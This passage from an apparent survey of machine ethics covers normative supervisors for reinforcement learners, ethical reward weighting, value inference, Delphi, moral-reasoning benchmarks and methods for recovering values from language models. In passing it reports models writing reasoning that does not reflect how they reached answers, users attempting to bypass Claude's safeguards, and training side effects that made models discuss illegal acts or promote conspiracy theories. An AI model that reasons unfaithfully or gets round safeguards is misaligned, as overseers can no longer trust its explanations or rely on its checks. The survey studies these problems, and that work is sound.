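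A supervisor that only removes forbidden moves needs a way to handle positions where every move breaks a norm. The alternative version uses weak constraints, which a solution may break for a penalty, so the solver can find the least serious violation. Someone has to rank the norms by setting these penalties.

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld made compliance part of what the agent learns. The reward vector has one component for points and another for compliance, based on the supervisor's judgments. The agent can then learn to avoid situations where it would have to break a norm, which a check on the next move alone could miss.

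Neufeld also tested a more complex set of norms, which required Pac-Man to be "benevolent". It included constitutive norms, under which one thing counts as another. For example, eating a ghost could count as harming it, and an ordinary norm could then forbid harm. Constitutive norms are a form of grounding, and in the treatment refusal case, one could specify that only a competent refusal counts as an autonomous decision.

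Norms are easier to revise when the supervisor filters moves during the game than when it only supplies rewards. With filtering, the agent complies from the start, and a change to a norm takes effect on the next move. An agent guided only by rewards breaks norms while it is learning to keep them, and it needs more training whenever a norm changes.

### Rewards that put ethics first

Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors design the rewards so that an agent that pursues its own goal also has reason to act ethically. The method produces what they call an ethical environment. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) sets out the definitions. The reward vector has a component for the agent's own objective and ethical components, and a strategy is ethically optimal if no other strategy does better on the ethical objective. An algorithm then finds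 the smallest ethical weight w for which every strategy that maximises the combined reward is ethically optimal:

combined reward = own reward + w × ethical reward

An invented example with a self-driving car shows how the weight works.

| Strategy | Trip reward | Safety reward | Combined, w = 1 | Combined, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the crossing without stopping | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
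| Stop for pedestrians | 7 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Stay in the garage | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When the weight w on the ethical reward is greater than 1.5, stopping for pedestrians scores higher than driving through, so the car avoids dangerous driving but loses 3 of the 10 points for the trip. It doesn't stay in the garage, because staying there is no safer than stopping and earns nothing for the trip. Using the smallest sufficient weight keeps the ethical reward from becoming needlessly large compared with the agent's own reward.

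The guarantee can require the car to give up a lot of trip reward for a very small gain in safety. Suppose a fourth strategy, stopping at every crossing even when it is empty, has a trip reward of 2 and a safety reward of 2.01. It is now the only ethically optimal strategy, but the car will choose it over stopping for pedestrians only if the safety weight is above 500. The car then gives up 5 points of trip reward for 0.01 of safety. A designer who considers this excessive has to change the safety reward, for instance by ignoring differences below some threshold.

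Later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues handles several values by ranking them. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* puts the values in a total order in which "achievement", which stands for the agent's own objective, is never first. The agent maximises the highest-ranked value, then the next, and so on. If safety ranks first and achievement second, the car behaves as in the example, with the same problem of small safety gains.

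Unlike a filter, this method can't guarantee good behaviour during training. Its guarantee covers only optimal strategies, so an agent that hasn't finished learning, or that finds only an approximate solution, may still drive through the crossing. The guarantee also depends on what the designer includes in the ethical reward. If the designer forgot cyclists, the method would find a weight that fully protects pedestrians but leaves cyclists unprotected.

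### Values that are not on the list

In every experiment where a program inferred weights, the researchers chose the list of values beforehand. The simulated firefighters had only two values, professionalism and proximity, and the researchers gave the learning program both labels. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that agents consider other goals only to break ties between options that serve their values equally well. Under that assumption, a simulation is a good test of an algorithm because researchers can compare each inferred weight with the true one, but a simulation can't provide evidence that the assumption holds for people.

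Leaving a value off the list would distort the weights inferred for the others. Suppose the traveller in the route example gives speed a weight of 0.3, safety 0.3 and scenery 0.4. Route A, along the coast, scores 1 on scenery, and route B scores 0.1. She chooses A, which totals 0.73 against 0.40 for B. A program that had only speed and safety on its list would assign speed more than 55 per cent of the weight, although she values the two equally. If both routes were equally scenic, she would choose the safer one, but the program would predict the faster one.

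More data from the coast would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong weights fit every trip. Researchers could measure how serious the problem is by giving simulated agents an extra value, hiding it from the learning program and testing the inferred weights in a new environment. They could also ask real travellers why they chose a route and add any missing reasons to the list. Such answers could have helped the Swiss study, since a traveller who chose the slower, less comfortable and more expensive train presumably had a reason that none of its three values covered.

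## Tests of values that language models learn implicitly

A program that infers how much weight a person gives to each value on a list can't find a value that its designers left off. A language model that learns values implicitly needs no list, but researchers have to test the trained model's behaviour or search its internal activity to find out which values it has learned.

### Delphi's accuracy and lapses

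Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, is the best-known early attempt. They further trained an existing language model with 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank. This collection has 1.7 million judgments but fewer separate human decisions, because a program generated variants of the originals by combining actions with different contexts, turning statements into questions and reversing rules. For example, it reversed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to produce the false statement that doing so is rude.

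On new examples from the same collection, Delphi's verdicts matched the crowd workers' 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent, or 82.8 per cent after seeing some examples, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples. GPT-3's improvement suggests that it scored lower partly because it was unfamiliar with the answers the test expected. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the data, so much of what it needed probably came from the model it was built on.

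Delphi learned to handle changes of context well without anyone writing explicit rules for them. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add context in this way. The added context always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's, and the size of the shift also agreed in 74.5 per cent of cases.

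Delphi's errors were harder to predict. In the human rights test, changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut its error rate from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent. The first wording can be read as a description of the world, so the two sets of answers don't strictly contradict each other. Delphi also recognised that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is rude in Vietnam, but wrongly called eating with the left hand normal in India.

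The public demonstration of Delphi received more than four million queries. An article in Nautilus, a science magazine, discussed Delphi alongside existing automated decisions, such as blocking an unusual card payment. Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi is an experiment and isn't ready to guide anyone's moral decisions.

### Delphi with symbolic constraints

Comparing Delphi with its hybrid version is a rare direct test of an implicit model against a neurosymbolic one. The hybrid looks for a consistent set of judgments in five steps:

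1. GPT-3 writes paraphrases, and a parser splits the situation into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts.
3. Another language model infers likely causes and effects. Rules based on Bernard Gert's ten moral principles, such as "do not kill", turn these into further judgments.
4. A solver chooses which judgments to keep.
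5. The majority of the remaining judgments decides the verdict.

In the fourth step, the solver maximises this score:

score = total weight of the judgments kept + number of contradictions avoided

Delphi's judgments of the whole situation and of its paraphrases each have a weight of 3. The rules and Delphi's judgments of the parts each have a weight of 1. Dropping a judgment therefore raises the score only if the number of remaining judgments it contradicts is greater than its weight. Suppose Delphi rates an act acceptable and four rules contradict that judgment. Keeping everything scores 3 + 4 = 7, while dropping Delphi's judgment scores 4 + 4 = 8, so the solver drops it. If only two rules contradict it, keeping all three judgments scores 5, and so does keeping Delphi's alone. The majority vote would condemn the act if all three are kept and accept it if only Delphi's is kept, and the published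 formula doesn't specify how to break the tie. The principles can together override Delphi's judgment, but none can do so alone.

The hybrid gained 3.7 per cent on difficult queries from the public demonstration and lost 2.0 per cent on ordinary examples. If both figures are percentage points, it improves overall accuracy only when difficult queries make up more than about 35 per cent of the total. It could still be the better choice with fewer difficult queries, since approving of genocide is a much worse mistake than misjudging a breach of etiquette.

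The gain on difficult queries is weaker evidence for symbolic rules than it seems. The researchers chose those queries partly because they were difficult for Delphi, so almost any system that made different mistakes would have had an advantage. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of Gert's principles from that of asking Delphi the same question in several ways. A vote among Delphi's answers to the paraphrases, without any rules, would show how much paraphrasing alone contributes.

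### Poor reasoning or poor measurement

By 2026, most researchers accepted that language models could make plausible moral judgments, but they disagreed about how well the models reasoned. One reason for doubt came from MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote criteria that a good analysis of each dilemma should meet, and when an automated judge checked models' answers, even the best models fell well short of meeting them.

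Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything that mattered, while the models wrote an open-ended analysis, which can omit a relevant point even if the model understands it. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too, and measured how much of the content of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics included in 100 dilemmas.

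| Model | Content captured by the model's rubric | Score of its open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have learned most of the relevant considerations. But the test may be too easy, since Llama 3.1 8B scores higher on it than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long list of general criteria will match many specific ones, and the measure doesn't penalize irrelevant entries. Researchers could check this by comparing a model's rubric for one dilemma with the philosophers' rubric for an unrelated one. If the two still matched closely, the measure would be too lenient.

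They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' rubrics were less general than the benchmark required. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, although the models' answers hadn't changed. This is good evidence that wording affected the original result, though a more general criterion is also easier to meet. The finding that the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the philosophers' is less secure, because GPT-5.4 helped to judge which considerations were unique and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, 4.44.

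Poor measurement therefore probably explains a good part of the apparent weakness. The open-ended scores still matter because users see the model's answers, not its rubrics. A hospital assistant might list competence as a relevant factor when asked for a rubric, then fail to mention it when a doctor asks about the feverish patient. A symbolic rule with competence among its conditions always checks it, although the value the rule receives may be wrong.

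### Whether stated reasons match choices

A language model's explanation of a moral choice looks like the readable record that explicit values provide. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations fit the choices they accompany. They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models, with three styles of prompt, and collected more than 600 responses. A judge model placed each response in one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles.

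The two highest stages accounted for 86 per cent of responses, compared with about 20 per cent in the paper's human baseline. Reasons and choices were broadly aligned, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, some models often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers classified as lower-stage. This gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for the large reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B.

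The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In one of the dilemmas, Heinz considers stealing a drug that his dying wife needs. People can defend either stealing it or refusing to with reasons from almost any stage, so assigning a stage to the choice requires an extra assumption. The paper also reports the models' divergence from the human baseline inconsistently, as 0.20 to 0.76 in one place and above 0.60 for every model in another, so its figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

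A more direct test would change the fact that the model gives as its reason. If a model recommends treating the feverish patient because she was not competent, researchers can tell it that she was competent and see whether the recommendation changes. A change would show that competence affects the recommendation, but not that the explanation is complete. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote out reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers.

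### Whether verdicts survive rewording

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (*Incoherent by Design?*, 2026) measured how consistent language models' responses are within a single ethical theory. They asked each model to respond as a deontologist (who judges acts by rules), a utilitarian (who judges them by consequences) or a virtue ethicist (who focuses on character). Each scenario came in three versions per theory. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the responses into modal logic, and the researchers checked each pair of responses for contradictions.

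Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the scenario. The upper figure is alarming, but it comes from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, all much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The three versions also varied the moral tension slightly while keeping the same background, so a different answer may sometimes have been right. Translation into logic can also introduce contradictions, as the experiments with theorem provers showed.

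Other evidence points to the same weakness. According to Zhu and Lazar, a 2026 study by Shaw and co-authors found that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. These studies suggest that language models can be inconsistent in ways that matter, but they don't show how often the strongest current models would contradict themselves about the same patient if two doctors had worded the notes differently.

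### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude models responded to ordinary users rather than to dilemmas chosen by researchers. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer required interpretation as well as facts.

The researchers defined a value broadly, as any normative consideration that appears to guide a response. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values that the assistant's replies stated or implied in each conversation. If a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". They then grouped similar labels with a clustering program and edited the group names by hand.

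The result was 3,307 distinct values, in a hierarchy with five top-level groups: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. The most common values were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent). Three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent of the conversations, or fewer than about 120. Autonomy took several forms, including "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "learner autonomy" in education.

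Context also affected which values appeared. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. To measure such links, the researchers compared the observed count O with the count E that they would expect if value and task were unrelated:

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

Here p is the value's share of all mentions and q is the task's share. Suppose 100 of 10,000 mentions concern patient autonomy and 200 come from questions about medical ethics. By chance alone, about 2 mentions would fall in both groups. If 30 do, r is about 20, far too large to be a coincidence. But r grows with the amount of data. A hundred times as many conversations with the same proportions would give an r of about 200, so a higher r can reflect a more common value rather than a closer link. Huang and colleagues use r to compare the strength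 of associations, and those comparisons need caution.

This hierarchy resembles a value taxonomy, but it has no property nodes and no program uses it to make decisions. It describes Claude's replies after the fact. It is still the best evidence here of the values a deployed model expresses, and it covers far more situations than any hand-built taxonomy. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 per cent of conversations, typically when the request was likely to violate its usage policy.

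The method can still miss, misname or misrank values:

- **Missing values:** the filter removed factual conversations, although a factual answer about a drug can reflect a choice about whether to mention its risks. To protect privacy, the system also deleted features found in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest values disappeared. Some uncommon ones survived, and the researchers used them to find possible attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards.
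- **Misnamed values:** human reviewers found that the labels represented the conversations accurately 98.8 per cent of the time. That is reassuring, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet also produced 91 per cent of the conversations, so the model mostly labelled its own replies. The extraction prompt treated helping users achieve what they value as evidence of a value, which may partly explain why helpfulness came first.
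- **Ranking:** the percentages count how often a value appears, not which one prevails in a conflict. Claude could mention patient autonomy in every medical conversation and still recommend overriding it.

### Written principles trained into the weights

Claude's developers had also written down the values they wanted it to have. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and co-authors at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a short list of principles in plain English. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and revises it. The developers then train the model on the revised answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace many of the human comparisons used in ordinary preference training. Developers now publish longer documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution.

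Writing the values in a document keeps some benefits of explicit form. Anyone can read the document, criticise it, propose changes and use it to judge the model. If the document requires respect for a competent patient's refusal of treatment and the model advises a doctor to ignore one, the patient can point to the sentence that the model violated. But nothing guarantees that the trained model will behave as the document says.

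Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how well the wording of a value predicts the effects of training a model on that value. They took 66 values from Anthropic's Constitution and trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time. They then placed each trained model in scenarios where two values conflicted and recorded which one its actions supported.

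They compared a = the model's original support for another value with a′ = its support after training:

- G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if support rose
- G = (a′ − a) / a if support fell

Suppose a model sides with honesty in 60 per cent of conflicts. If training it to be empathetic raises that share to 80 per cent, G is 0.5, because the training has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. If the share instead falls to 45 per cent, G is −0.25.

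Similarity between the descriptions of two values barely predicted how much training on one would help the other (its correlation with G was only 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity patterns, recorded while it applied the values, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest correlation that any such measure could reach was about 0.89 rather than 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training for empathy may affect honesty more than training for honesty affects empathy.

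A program compared the descriptions by turning them into vectors, so the result doesn't show that a thoughtful reader would do as badly. Training on one value at a time also differs from training on a whole constitution. Still, the finding is a strong reason not to expect an edit to have only its stated effect. Liu and colleagues cite related work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Changing one number in a weighted taxonomy can also have surprising effects, but anyone can calculate them before the system goes into use.

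### Recovering readable values from a trained model

Researchers can also start from the trained model and try to recover a readable account of its values. Obj-Disco, which Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) describe in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, tries to explain a reward signal as a combination of a few objectives in plain English:

reward ≈ C(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ)

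Each r is a score for one objective, such as conciseness, and C combines the scores, for example as a weighted sum. The method needs copies of the model saved at several points during training. It builds its explanation one objective at a time:

1. Find prompts for which the current objectives predict the reward badly.
2. Show a language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
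3. Select the proposed objective that most reduces the error.
4. Use other language models to check that its description is clear enough to score answers by, and check that its scores change in a regular way during training.

The process continues until it reaches the user's chosen number of objectives. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin report that these objectives consistently capture more than 90 per cent of reward behaviour for popular open-source reward models. In one case study, the method showed that training had made a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, a side effect that other methods rarely detected.

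A description can match a reward and still be wrong. The program used to study drivers on Shanghai's roads matched their behaviour exactly but assigned some of them the wrong weights. Similarly, if longer answers are usually more thorough, "thoroughness" could explain a reward that favours length. Testing short, thorough answers against long, padded ones would show which one is rewarded. The unexplained part of the reward may also contain a rare but important incentive. The method also needs the reward signal and the saved copies, so people outside a company usually can't apply it to that company's models.

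Liu and colleagues represented each value numerically as the average difference between a model's internal activity on responses that support the value and its activity on responses that oppose it. The patterns of similarity between values were alike across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. The researchers used these representations to organize 266 values, adapted from Huang and colleagues' study, into a taxonomy. They report that it fits the effects of training better than existing taxonomies do. A person can read this taxonomy, but moving a value to another branch would not change the model.

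### A separate value module

A designer can instead keep the component that handles values outside the main model. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents the Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT), which adds a small network to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The network reads the main model's internal activity and scores how safe the response appears. It then calculates which change would raise that score and converts the result into a few extra vectors, which the main model uses as it writes. The network repeats this calculation at every step, so its guidance can become stronger if the response starts to appear unsafe.

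Chen, Sun and colleagues tested SVGT on four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They report that it generally reduced harmfulness scores by more than 70 per cent without making the text less fluent. With the two largest models, the module also scored the safe response better than the harmful one in more than 90 per cent of random pairs.

SVGT's module is separate from the main model, but a reader can't find values such as autonomy or wellbeing in it, because it learns from examples labelled safe or harmful and stores what it learns as numbers. Developers can remove or replace the module without retraining the main model, which makes revision easier. To change what counts as harmful, though, they have to supply new labels and retrain the module. The treatment refusal case would be difficult for SVGT, because forcing treatment on a competent patient and letting a confused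 one die are both harmful, and a single score doesn't show which value is at stake.

### Implicit learning by the six criteria

The evidence on implicit learning is uneven. The following table separates the main measurements from what they suggest.

| Criterion | Measured result | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of new cases | Delphi matched 92.8% of new judgments from its own collection | Learned values cover everyday cases that no rule-writer would list |
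| Consistency | Three small models contradicted themselves at rates of up to 78% | Larger models may also be sensitive to wording, at an unknown rate |
| Ease of inspection | Obj-Disco captured over 90% of reward behaviour | Developers can find some hidden incentives, but the names may be wrong |
| Ease of revision | Similarity of wording had a correlation of 0.05 with the effects of training | An edit to a written constitution may have effects that its text doesn't suggest |
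| Cost of construction | Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth of its training data | Adapting a capable model needs far fewer judgments than starting from nothing |
| Fidelity to what people value | Delphi's verdicts matched those of mainly educated white Americans | Agreement with other groups is probably lower |

How easily a model adapts depends on the concepts it already has. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) made simulated learners choose repeatedly among actions that people had rated. Learners with more human-like judgments of which actions are similar learned the ratings faster and chose fewer immoral actions while learning. For example, a learner that sees stealing sweets as similar to stealing money can generalise from a penalty for one to the other. An explicit system can make the same generalisation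 from a single rule against theft, but somebody has to write the rule and define theft.

Fidelity is the least certain entry in the table. A high score against annotators' labels shows that a model predicts those annotators' judgments, but patients may disagree with them about when a refusal of treatment should count. Researchers could ask patients, doctors and a current model to judge the same set of refusals, varying the patient's competence, the risk and the wording. The results would show whose judgments the model matches, and whether it changes its verdict for reasons that patients and doctors would accept.
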